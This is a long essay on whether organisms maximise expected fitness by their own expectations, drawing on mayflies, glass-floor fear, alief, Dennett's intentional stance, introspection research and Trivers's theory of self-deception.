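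Another animal treats capture as costing only 10, but overestimates every danger tenfold. If the true danger is 2 per cent, it estimates 20 per cent and calculates an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2. The accurate animal calculates 0.02 × 100, which is also 2, so both flee. If the danger is half a per cent, both calculate 0.5 and stay. For any danger *p*, cost *C* and degree of exaggeration *k*,

*p* × *C* = (*kp*) × (*C*/*k*).

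Once the danger is above 10 per cent, the second animal can't exaggerate it tenfold, since no probability is higher than 1, but by then it is already fleeing. We could watch both animals for years without seeing a difference in when they flee. Increasing the loss from fleeing would raise both thresholds equally at first, but it could eventually reveal a difference. If that loss were 20, the accurate animal would flee once the danger passed 20 per cent, but the second would never flee, because it counts capture as a loss of only 10.

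Desert seeds raise a similar problem. Suppose 90 per cent of dormant seeds survive each year, plants don't compete, and a seed that germinates in a bad year leaves no offspring. The best fraction to germinate is half if good years come 65 per cent of the time and each plant then leaves three surviving seeds. The best fraction is also half if good years come about 55 per cent of the time and each plant then leaves ten. So a botanist who knows only that half the seeds germinate can't tell how often the plant "expects" a good year.

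A second decision that depends on the same danger may also help. Suppose the predators are lions, and after they have left, an animal can search for scraps worth 5 but loses 1 by searching. An accurate animal searches if the probability that lions were there is more than 20 per cent. An animal that exaggerates this probability tenfold searches if it is more than 2 per cent, so it wastes far more time searching. But if it also values lions' scraps at a tenth of their worth, the two animals again behave alike.

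The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices, but his method assumes that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever the state of the world. We can check this for some outcomes, for example by comparing how hard an animal will work for meat when lions are about and when they aren't. We can't do this with capture by a lion, because it never happens when there are no lions. Evidence about the animal's internal states might help, but it would have to distinguish the animal's estimate of the danger from its dread of capture.

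This matters for error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000. They argued that if one kind of mistake has usually done more harm than another, selection favours a bias towards the less harmful mistake. In the example of flight and capture, suppose an animal faces a 2 per cent danger a hundred times and flees every time. It loses 100 units in all by fleeing, and 98 of its flights are unnecessary, but it avoids about two captures that would have lost it 200.

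The theory gives a good reason to expect many false alarms. But the animal need not overestimate danger, because an animal with accurate estimates would flee just as often if it gave full weight to the harm of being caught. Selection might favour exaggerated beliefs if it couldn't easily adjust the animal's values. Samuelson and Swinkels's food-lover is the opposite case, in which a strong desire makes up for an estimate that is too low.

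### Does selection favour good updating?

We might still hope that selection would make expectations accurate. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, a paper by Okasha, asks whether selection favours animals that revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing probabilities in response to evidence. He imagines an animal whose number of offspring depends on its action and on which predator is near:

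| | No predator (probability 1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Without further information, the animal should stay, for an average of 5. Now suppose it gets a reliable signal that a predator is near, but not which kind. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a snake as

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3.

Climbing then has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 4, or about 2.67, and fleeing has 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2, or about 1.33. The animal should therefore climb when it gets the signal and stay when it doesn't, which gives it an average of 6.33 over all occasions. A cautious animal that always flees when it gets the signal, to be sure of at least 1, averages 5.67.

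Okasha proves that this holds generally. An animal's overall expected payoff is the sum of its expected payoffs after each possible signal, each weighted by how often that signal occurs. Choosing the best action after each signal makes every part of the sum as large as possible, so any policy that chooses a worse action after even one signal does worse overall.

This result is about actions, and Okasha says it doesn't show how the animal chooses them. The animal could have accurate internal estimates, update them by Bayes' rule and maximise expected offspring. It could also just follow the rule "climb if you get the signal".

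Even if the animal estimates probabilities, its estimates needn't be accurate. In this example, climbing is better than fleeing if the chance of a snake, given the signal, is above 40 per cent. An animal that puts the chance at 45 per cent will therefore climb, and leave as many offspring as one that correctly puts it at 67 per cent. Selection could favour one over the other only if the estimate also affected other decisions.

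The mayfly's apparent indifference to evidence doesn't rule out Bayesian updating either. Suppose that in ancestral surroundings the odds were 10,000 to 1 that a strongly polarising surface was water, and that a dry feel is 100 times as likely on asphalt as on water. An ideal Bayesian mayfly starting from those odds would still put the odds of water at 100 to 1 after touching the road, and would probably lay her eggs. These numbers are invented, and a simple rule explains the behaviour with fewer assumptions, but we can't tell which explanation is right by watching the mayfly lay her eggs on the road.

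Okasha's argument also assumes that selection favours the highest expected number of offspring. This assumption can be false when a whole population shares the same risks, and another way of updating might then do better. Okasha concludes that there is some reason to expect Bayesian updating to evolve, but that the case is not conclusive. He adds that people are notoriously bad at estimating conditional probabilities.

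### An internal estimate of fitness

The expectations in these examples concern rain, juice, water or predators. Tyler's defence would be stronger if organisms also had some internal estimate of fitness itself. In *Extensive fitness and human cooperation*, van Hateren (2015) proposes that they do. He distinguishes an organism's true fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction at a given moment, from an estimate of that rate within its own physiology. He uses "estimate" in a technical sense that doesn't imply anything deliberate.

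On this theory, the estimate controls how much the organism varies its behaviour. When the estimate is high, things are going well and the organism should change little. When it is low, carrying on as before is likely to end badly, so the organism should try more things, even though most will fail. Van Hateren suggests that variability is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the estimate, so if the estimate fell from 2 to 0.5, behaviour would become about four times as variable. He makes a similar claim about hereditary variation over many generations. In his simulations, populations that adjusted their variability in this way outcompeted those that didn't.

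The simulations show that such a mechanism could evolve, but not that real organisms have one. Van Hateren thinks the estimate is spread throughout the organism, so he doesn't expect to find a single physiological quantity that represents fitness. An estimate spread out in this way is hard to distinguish from a collection of separate responses. For example, a hungry animal may search more widely and an overheated one may move about more, without anything combining hunger and heat into an estimate of reproduction.

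We could look for a difference by exposing similar animals to unrelated problems, such as food shortage and parasites, that lower expected reproduction by the same amount. If one estimate controls variability, both problems should make behaviour more variable to a similar degree. If the responses are separate, we have no particular reason to expect the increases to match. The test isn't decisive, because van Hateren also thinks an organism should vary some kinds of behaviour more than others, depending on the problem.

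Van Hateren's theory also supports Tyler less than it may seem to. It separates behaviour whose effects selection or learning has already established, which organisms should carry out automatically, from behaviour whose effects they can't foresee. The fitness estimate affects only the second kind. Laying eggs on polarising surfaces seems to be the first kind, so a mayfly could do it without using any estimate of her fitness.

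### "By their own expectations"

Tyler claimed that organisms maximise expected fitness, but that their expectations may not match reality. A biologist's forecast can't be the expectation he meant, because it isn't the organism's own. A biologist today would forecast no offspring from eggs laid on an asphalt road, so a mayfly that lays its eggs there fails to maximise expected fitness according to that forecast.

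Built-in regularities can give the claim some content if biologists identify them independently of the failure they are supposed to explain. The hypothesis that mayflies respond to strong horizontal polarisation as if it meant water predicts that they will come to black plastic and ignore matt black cloth. If they had preferred the cloth, the hypothesis would have been wrong. To say that mayflies maximise fitness by this expectation, we would also have to show that their choices work well where the surface really is water, for example by checking whether eggs survive better in the parts of a creek that mayflies prefer than in the parts they avoid.

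The claim that organisms maximise expected fitness has no content if we infer the expectation from whatever the organism does. If a mayfly lays her eggs on a road, a defender can say that she expected water there. The defender can say the same of a mayfly that lays hers on cloth, and can say that one that never lays any expected every site to be bad. A defender could likewise say that people who choose to have no children "expect" children to reduce their number of descendants, even if those people would deny it.

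Learned predictions and forecasts from a model are harder to invent in this way, because new information should change them. Someone who avoided having children only because they expected children to reduce their number of descendants should want children after learning otherwise. If a defender again assigns the mistaken expectation to a part of the person that the information doesn't reach, that part has an expectation only in the sense that a desert plant does. The defender would still need evidence of the expectation other than the person's decision not to have children.

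## Are an instinct's expectations beliefs, and whose are they?

If part of a person can expect something that the person doesn't, is that expectation a belief, and whose is it? A glass floor is a useful test case, because people standing on one can fear a fall that they know won't happen.

In 2007, a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2008) quotes a newspaper report about a visitor who held the side wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, and didn't dare move towards the transparent centre. Even if this visitor knows that steel supports hold the walkway up, and would say that it is safe, something in her still reacts as though she might fall.

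### Information that isn't belief

Stich (1978) argued in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* that the mind uses a lot of information that people don't hold as beliefs. He called the states that carry this information "subdoxastic", roughly "below belief". For example, English speakers can usually hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, but often can't say which rule it breaks. Even if their brains store the rule, it isn't one of the speakers' beliefs.

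Another of Stich's examples comes from the vision scientist Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, people saw that section in front of or behind the rest. Their brains had presumably measured the difference between the two images, but the viewers couldn't say why some dots looked closer.

Stich proposed two marks of belief. One is access, meaning that people can normally say what they believe if asked. The other is that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose a linguist believes that if English has a certain rule, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that English has the rule, she will probably conclude that Chomsky is seriously mistaken. But if her brain only uses the rule to understand speech, she won't draw that conclusion, because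 the rule is largely isolated from her beliefs.

The visitor's reaction on the walkway seems to be isolated in much the same way. If she believed she was about to fall, she would have reason to think the guard was about to fall too, and to warn everyone else to get off. She does neither, and knowing about the steel supports doesn't remove her fear. By this test, her reaction isn't a belief. Calling it subdoxastic stretches Stich's term a little, since he was describing states that help to produce beliefs, and this one produces fear and a tight grip.

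The isolation isn't complete. If the guard shouted that a panel had cracked, her fear would presumably rise sharply, so some of her beliefs do affect it. This suggests that the boundary between beliefs and subdoxastic states may be gradual, as does one of Stich's own examples. The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one altered to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so the information wasn't as inaccessible as a rule of grammar. Stich admits that the intuition that such information isn't a belief is weakest here. He replies that the question would lead the men to form a new belief, whereas someone who is asked for her mother's maiden name recalls a belief she already had.

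A gradual boundary can still be useful, like the one between childhood and adulthood. It would be more of a problem if one of Stich's two marks could occur without the other. A later discussion, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the hypothetical example of someone who is ready to judge that a rule of grammar is true but doesn't draw conclusions from it. That person believes the rule by the test of access but not by the test of inference. Stich's hunch was that a single mechanism explains why the two marks usually occur together.

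For animals, the test of inference is more useful, because they can't tell us what they believe. If a rat presses its lever less from the start after sugar water has made it ill, it has combined two things it learned separately. This is some evidence that the rat has a belief about sugar water, though it is much less than a linguist can do. Mayflies that lay their eggs on dry asphalt provide no such evidence of a belief about water.

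### Treating a system as rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a more permissive view. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its composition and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do whatever furthers its goals according to those beliefs.

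Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He applied the strategy to people, birds, clams and even plants. He suggested that in a place with late spring storms, we should plant apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". We could say the same of desert seeds that wait for heavier rain.

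This doesn't allow us to attribute beliefs to everything. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Attributing this belief and desire to the lectern correctly predicts that it won't move, but we already knew that and chose them to fit. Someone who says a mayfly "expected" water, with no evidence except that she laid her eggs on a road, makes the same mistake.

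The usual objection to Dennett is that his view gives a thermostat beliefs, since we can predict that it will turn the boiler off when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett largely accepts this, but points out how minimal such a belief is. If an engineer connected the same device to a water tank or a train, the same internal state would be "about" the water level or the train's speed. If the engineer then added ways to see people shivering, look up the weather and buy fuel from the cheapest supplier, the device would be much harder to connect to anything else without rebuilding it, and it would be more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of the room.

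Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a stricter answer. He thinks we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common, a requirement he calls the unity condition. Suppose an animal in the water waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so we gain nothing by saying that it wants food. Another animal responds to smells, sounds and tracks by running, swimming, climbing or digging. These responses have little in common except that each is likely to get it food, so we gain something by attributing beliefs and desires to it. We might even predict that it will dig for food without ever having seen it dig.

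On the evidence so far, mayflies laying eggs on asphalt fail the unity condition, because a single rule about horizontally polarised light covers nearly everything they do there. Thermostats fail it too, so Bennett can accept most of Dennett's approach without having to say that thermostats have beliefs.

If we say that the visitor on the glass floor believes it is safe, we can predict that she will step onto the walkway and tell her friends that they can too. If we say that she believes she might fall, we can predict that she will grip the guard's arm. Dennett says that when people seem to have contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe. But the two predictions don't seem equally good here, because she wouldn't have left the rim if she thought the floor might give way. It is probably better to say that she believes the floor is safe, and to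 explain her grip from the design stance, as the effect of a mechanism that reacts to visible drops.

That explanation is about a part of her, which makes it subpersonal in the terms Dennett introduced in 1969. A subpersonal explanation concerns what goes on in a person's brain and nervous system, and a personal-level one concerns what the person thinks, feels or does. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists say that one component of working memory rehearses speech-like sounds, and they mean that the component does this, not the person. In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, Dennett likewise says that the person, not any of the person's parts, is the subject of conscious access.

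Philosophers disagree about how sharp this distinction is. According to Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, Dennett originally thought that mental items belong only in non-mechanistic explanations, so it made no sense to identify them with brain states. He later stopped treating the personal level as fully independent, and Hornsby complains in the abstract that many philosophers now use "sub-personal" very loosely. Dänzer, in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, proposes applying the distinction first to descriptions, according to what they are about, and only then to explanations. "She thinks the floor will hold" is about the visitor, and "her visual system has detected a drop" is about part of her. Both can be true, even if her visual system sets off a response that suits a real cliff.

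### How a signal can be false

A state of one part of an organism can also be mistaken, according to the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who both based meaning on biological function. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood is how hearts helped our ancestors survive, and a heart that stops still has that function. Similarly, a signal can have the function of indicating something even when that thing isn't there, and the signal is then mistaken.

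Dretske's basic idea was that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Millikan paid more attention to how the rest of the organism uses the state. On her account, roughly, it represents whatever has to be true for that use to succeed in the way it did for the organism's ancestors. Retreating from a drop helped people's ancestors only if they could otherwise have fallen. The visitor's reaction therefore represents something like "you could fall here". That is false on the walkway, though she has no false belief about it.

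Millikan also argued that some simple signals both describe a situation and direct behaviour. She called them "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A hen's food call, for example, means both that food is there and that her chicks should come. The chicks don't need to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat it. The visitor's reaction could be a signal of this kind, meaning something like "drop here, get back".

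If so, there may be no answer to whether an animal that flees too readily overestimates the danger or gives too much weight to the harm, because a pushmi-pullyu signal needn't contain an estimate of the danger separate from a dread of it.

The standard objection to basing meaning on function uses the example of a frog, which snaps at passing flies but also at other small dark things that move. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the signal that triggers the snap is false if it means "fly" but true if it means "small dark thing". Most small dark moving things in the frog's natural surroundings were flies, so the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that we can't tell from natural selection which meaning is correct.

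Defenders can reply that only one of the two properties explains why snapping was useful. Suppose an ancestral frog snapped at 100 small dark things, 95 of them flies and five of them bits of bark. Only the flies fed it, so snapping spread because it caught flies. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle whether the signal means "fly", "insect" or "food", since the flies were all three. Dennett and Bennett both accept that an animal's thoughts may be somewhat indeterminate, and it seems unsurprising that a frog's signals would be too.

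Bennett discusses an animal that catches flies and sometimes bits of bark that the wind blows past. Dennett would use evolution to decide what the animal thinks it is catching, but Bennett doesn't believe we have to. He points out that people attributed thoughts to animals long before anyone had a theory of evolution. We can instead look at what else the animal does. If it pursues flies in other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have reason to say that it wants flies and is mistaken when it catches bark. If it does nothing else involving flies or bark, perhaps this behaviour isn't enough reason to attribute beliefs to it.

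The frog problem arises again with the glass floor, because the visitor's reaction could signal either "you could fall here", which is false, or only "visible drop", which is true. The argument from function favours "you could fall here", because retreating from a drop saved lives only where a fall was possible. By the same argument, the mayfly's response to polarised light signals water, which is false when the light is reflected from a road.

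Tyler needs an expectation that can be mistaken and that we don't have to infer from the failure it explains, and this gives him one. But the mayfly's signal is about water, not descendants. Selection favoured the response because it led to descendants, but it favoured every adaptation for that reason. If that were enough to make the signal about descendants, fear, sweetness and polarised light would all have the same meaning. The meaning has to come from a more specific condition that explains why each response worked when it did. For the mayfly this is water, and for the taste of sugar it is probably energy.

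Pleasure might be a better candidate for representing fitness, as Tyler suggested. Suppose the brain uses pleasure to weigh food against sex or safety, and that this worked for our ancestors because greater pleasure usually went with a greater gain in fitness. On an account like Millikan's, the strength of the pleasure could then represent the size of the gain. But if pleasure compensates for an animal's mistakes, as it does for Samuelson and Swinkels's food-lover, its strength needn't match the size of the gain.

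### Aliefs

Tamar Gendler thinks reactions like the visitor's need their own name, and she calls them "aliefs" because they are associative, automatic and arational. A typical alief links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the walkway, the visitor's alief links the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to retreat. Gendler puts it into words as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

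Gendler rejects several more familiar explanations. The visitor doesn't doubt that the floor is safe, since she would bet on it, and she hasn't forgotten that it is. Her reaction also differs from what the philosopher H. H. Price called a half-belief, which people drop when it becomes inconvenient. Price described a man who normally avoids walking under ladders but goes straight under one when he is late for a train. Gendler says that if her child were in danger across a chasm, she could cross a glass bridge to reach him, but she would still hesitate and shudder.

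An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues suggests that imagination doesn't explain such reactions either. An experimenter poured sugar from the same container into two bottles. Participants labelled one bottle "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", choosing which label went where. Many were then reluctant to have a drink sweetened from the second bottle. Imagining what its label said would have meant imagining that it contained no cyanide, so Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" had set off its usual associations despite the "not". She also relies on experiments in which exposure to certain words seemed to change people's behaviour. Other researchers have had trouble repeating some well-known results of this kind, but the case of the glass floor doesn't depend on them.

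Critics object that an alief may be nothing new. Gendler considers whether it is just a bundle of a thought, a feeling and an impulse. She replies that needing three terms to describe a state doesn't show that it has three separable parts, and that beliefs and desires may have developed out of simpler clusters like a baby's "Mama, warmth and comfort, purse lips to drink". Eric Mandelbaum raises a related objection in *Against Alief* (2013). If an alief represents the world as being a certain way, it is unclear how it differs from familiar states such as beliefs, but if it is only a set of associations, it can't explain as much behaviour as Gendler wants it to.

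Her reply shows only that an alief could be a single state. We could look for evidence by giving frightened visitors a drug that reduces fear. If they calmed down but felt just as strong an urge to step back, the feeling and the urge would be at least partly separate, and "alief" would look more like a convenient name for things that often occur together. Either way, the visitors' considered opinion would still be that the floor is safe.

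*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* challenges even that conclusion. Gendler says that beliefs respond to evidence and aliefs don't, and Stich says that beliefs combine freely with each other. The paper argues that what people say often fails to meet these standards, and that their unspoken reactions come closer to meeting them than we might suppose. The statements and the reactions would then have an equal claim to be beliefs. Some philosophers accept that when the two conflict, people believe contradictory things and are to that extent irrational.

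This argument has some merit, since people can get used to a glass floor by walking on it, which looks a little like learning from evidence. Gendler would say that they are forming new associations. But on the visitor's first day, her opinion that the floor is safe and her fear don't seem equal. Her opinion affects what she tells her friends, whether she lets her children follow her and what she would think if the walkway closed, while her fear mostly affects how she stands and moves. The argument is more convincing for attitudes such as prejudice, where an unspoken reaction may influence many kinds of decision for years.

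### Whose expectation is it?

Biologists who say that an organism "expects" something could have at least four holders in mind. The answers are quite different even when the facts are the same:

| Holder | Visitor on the glass floor | Mayfly on the road |
|---|---|---|
| The organism | Believes that the floor will hold | Probably has no belief about the surface |
| A mechanism within it | Signals that she could fall | Signals water |
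| The lineage | Ancestors who kept back from drops survived more often | Ancestors that laid eggs on such surfaces left more offspring |
| The observer | Predicts that she will come to no harm | Predicts that none of the eggs will survive |

The lineage is the easiest to rule out as the holder of the expectation. Biologists often attribute aims to things that have no minds, including genes. Ågren and Patten (2022), in *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing*, defend the practice as a source of hypotheses, provided that biologists check them with mathematical models. They quote Richard Dawkins, who allowed himself to talk as if genes had conscious aims so long as he could translate this "back into respectable terms". "The lineage expects shiny dark surfaces to be water" translates into a statement about which mayflies left offspring in the past. That statement is still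 true when a mayfly lands on a road, so it isn't a mistaken expectation.

Woodford (2016), in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, distinguishes three attitudes to purposes in biology: that talk of them is false, that it is useful shorthand for a more complicated story about causes, and that natural selection gives organisms real goals. We could take the same attitudes to expectations. Woodford puts Mayr in the first group, because on Mayr's account the warbler needs no goal to migrate. This seems a bit severe, since Mayr was willing to call the bird's behaviour purposive. But even if selection gives organisms real goals, they need not have beliefs about how to reach them, since a cactus could have survival as a goal without expecting anything.

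The claim that organisms maximise fitness by their own expectations is clearest if the expectations belong to the whole organism, but then it is often false. Gendler says she would be as certain of getting safely across a glass bridge as an opaque one, but would still hesitate on the glass. If she had as much to gain from crossing either bridge, and were maximising her expected fitness by her own beliefs, she would treat them alike. A defender of the claim might say that she reasonably avoids the glass because fear is unpleasant, but then she is weighing comfort as well as fitness.

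The claim fits these examples better if the expectations belong to mechanisms. The visitor's reaction would have been roughly the best one if she had been at the edge of a cliff, and the mayfly's behaviour would have been roughly the best if the road had been water. But an organism has many mechanisms, and their signals can conflict with each other and with its beliefs. To calculate expected fitness, we need one probability for each outcome. Suppose the visitor's considered judgement is that the chance of a fall is one in a billion, but her fear would be appropriate if the chance were one in ten. A defender of the claim has to say which of these is her own expectation. If the defender chooses her judgement when she steps onto the walkway and her fear when she grabs the guard, the claim is empty again because it fits whatever she does.

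A biologist can avoid this problem by stating one set of probabilities in advance. But these aren't the organism's own expectations, so the biologist can't use them to excuse its failures.

The same choice arises when someone eats a second bowl of ice cream, knowing it is bad for them and expecting to feel slightly sick. If anything expects the ice cream to improve their chances of having children, it is at most the mechanism behind their taste for sugar, and even that probably signals only that the food contains energy.

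## Do people's unstated motives serve fitness?

Tyler acknowledged that people rarely say they care about their fitness and that many claim to be altruists, but he thought we shouldn't believe them. In his view, people want to look altruistic, but they lie badly and are good at detecting lies, so the best way to look like an altruist is to believe you are one and explain away your selfish acts. He called consciousness "part of the brain's PR department" and concluded that nobody should expect to find their real motives by introspection.

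This argument can defend the claim that people pursue fitness against what they say about their own motives, but it doesn't establish the claim. To establish it, Tyler would need to show that people are often wrong about why they act, that they are wrong because they act from some other motive, and that this motive is fitness.

### Selfish genes and unselfish parents

One of Tyler's critics replied that he had confused two kinds of selfishness. A mother who sits up all night with her sick child is psychologically altruistic, because she is acting for the child's sake. Her behaviour is also "selfish" in the metaphorical sense that biologists apply to genes, because it helps copies of her genes to survive. Someone who avoids having children because they are a lot of work is psychologically selfish, but does nothing to help copies of their genes survive.

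Selection may have favoured parents who love their children, but that doesn't mean a mother loves her children because she wishes to spread her genes.

We could look for an unstated wish to spread one's genes in cases where helping a child doesn't raise the parent's fitness. Suppose a mother learns that the hospital gave her another couple's baby by mistake. If she really wanted to spread her genes, she should lose interest in the child, apart from any worry about what people would think, whereas if she loves the child, she should go on nursing it. Some parents might care a little less, since people do value having children of their own, but they would usually admit to that wish.

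The critic thought that secret motives were unnecessary anyway, since evolution can explain people's ordinary feelings, and even their self-deception, without them.

### How well do people know why they act?

Tyler's claim about introspection has better support. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

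Nisbett and Wilson thought that if people can't observe the causes of their choices, they explain them by judging which causes would be plausible, much as an outsider would. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of the students who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' reports about their own minds were apparently no better than the other students' guesses.

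On this view, people can still be right about themselves when the true cause is a plausible one. They may also be right more often than these studies suggest. In another study, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and then had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Students rarely mentioned the word pairs, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. But about half of the students who gave the expected answers would probably have given them anyway, so some of these explanations may have been correct. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the causes they studied were often only part of the explanation, that they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the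 effect of position to avoid looking silly.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused a decision with its causes. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the stockings and that the last pair seemed the softest, without knowing why it seemed so. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much here, because Tyler's claim was about why people do things.

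The stocking study also can't show that any particular shopper was wrong, because some would have chosen the pair on the right wherever it was. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no research programme continued its work. They offered their own experiments on "choice blindness" as a remedy.

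Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the reasons. On three of these occasions, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants spotted 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the detection rate was still no more than 26 per cent. Participants missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones, though they did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose.

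Most participants then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Their explanations were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices. Some praised features that only the rejected face had, so these explanations can't have described the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the rejected photograph looked solemn, so they retained some trace of what they had liked.

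Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps and politely said nothing. The effect has also appeared with other kinds of choice. Members of the same group secretly switched products that people had just tasted or smelled, and people detected no more than a third of the switches overall. Even when the switch was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half the time. McLaughlin and Somerville, who weren't part of the group, found in 2013 that people also missed most of the switches when choosing between pensions.

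These experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons. It is less clear how often they do so when nobody has tricked them. Johansson and colleagues suggest that people may usually invent their reasons, since the real and invented explanations were so alike. But true and false explanations can easily sound alike, and someone who has forgotten which face they picked may still know what they generally find attractive.

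People can also make these mistakes without a hidden motive. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, distinguish motives for not knowing oneself from limits on self-knowledge that don't involve motives. Shoppers have no obvious reason to hide from themselves a preference for stockings on the right. They may just have favoured the pair they saw last because they habitually looked at everything before choosing.

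A motive for denying what influenced us seems more likely when the truth would be embarrassing. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when there are other witnesses, but persistently deny that the others influenced them. Even this denial may not be self-protection, because people who only heard the experiments described also predicted that witnesses would have no effect. But they may have predicted this because they preferred to think well of human nature, including their own.

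### Deceiving yourself to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that selection might favour false beliefs about oneself because they make lies harder to detect. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* describes three signs that he thought betray a liar: nervousness, stiffness from trying to hide it, and the mental effort of inventing a story and suppressing the truth. People who believe their own story should show fewer of these signs. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) add that self-deceivers may face less retribution if someone discovers the deception. They also argue that self-deception lets people display more confidence than they should have, which brings many social advantages.

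Whether self-deception is better for fitness than conscious lying depends on how well other people detect lies. Suppose a lie brings 10 units of fitness if it works and loses 20 if it fails. If a conscious liar fails 30 per cent of the time, they gain 7 − 6 = 1 unit on average. If a self-deceiver fails 10 per cent of the time, they gain 9 − 2 = 7. Self-deception is then better if acting on the false belief does less than 6 units of harm in other ways, for example by leading someone to accept a fight they will lose. But if conscious liars fail only 12 per cent of the time, they gain 6.4 units, and self-deception is better only if the false belief does less than 0.6 units of harm.

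Laboratory studies usually find that people detect lies only slightly better than chance, which is a problem for Tyler's assumption that they are good at it. People may do better with spouses and colleagues, whose normal behaviour they know, or when more is at stake.

Self-deception also raises a philosophical puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains that the deceiver seems to have to believe something and its opposite, and to carry out a plan without knowing about it. According to the Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science, Trivers answered that the brain tends to store the true information unconsciously and the false information consciously. This leaves open whether the unconscious information counts as a belief. People could also deceive themselves without storing the truth anywhere, if they stopped looking for evidence as soon as they got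 some good news.

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether the prospect of persuading others makes people overconfident. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test and then privately estimated their chances of being in the top two of a randomly selected group of four. They could win money for accurate estimates. Before making them, half the participants learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. A follow-up experiment with 400 people repeated this part:

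| Experiment | Average estimate, expecting to persuade | Average estimate, not expecting to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 62.0% | 57.8% | 4.2 points |
| Follow-up | 60.8% | 54.4% | 6.4 points |

The first result was only just statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (*p* = 0.049), and it is no longer significant if we leave out one very unconfident person in the comparison group. The follow-up result is stronger (*p* = 0.006). Since exactly half of participants can be in the top two, accurate estimates should have averaged 50 per cent. The prospect of persuading someone therefore accounts for about a third of the excess confidence in the first experiment and about three fifths in the second. The rest needs another explanation, such as the pleasure of thinking well of oneself.

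To test whether confidence helps, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, so luck made some more confident than others who had done equally well. Each participant then met four "employers" and told them his or her chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates of that chance by about 0.32 points. Confidence still raised the estimates when the researchers controlled for the numbers participants stated, so some of the effect probably came from their manner.

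These results suggest that self-deception gave participants only a small advantage. An extra 4 to 6 points of confidence would raise an employer's estimate by 1 or 2 points. The benefit might also depend on how gullible the employers are. In sessions where employers first had a short lesson in detecting lies, confidence didn't seem to help. But the random feedback in those sessions happened to be nearly always correct, so we can't learn much from them.

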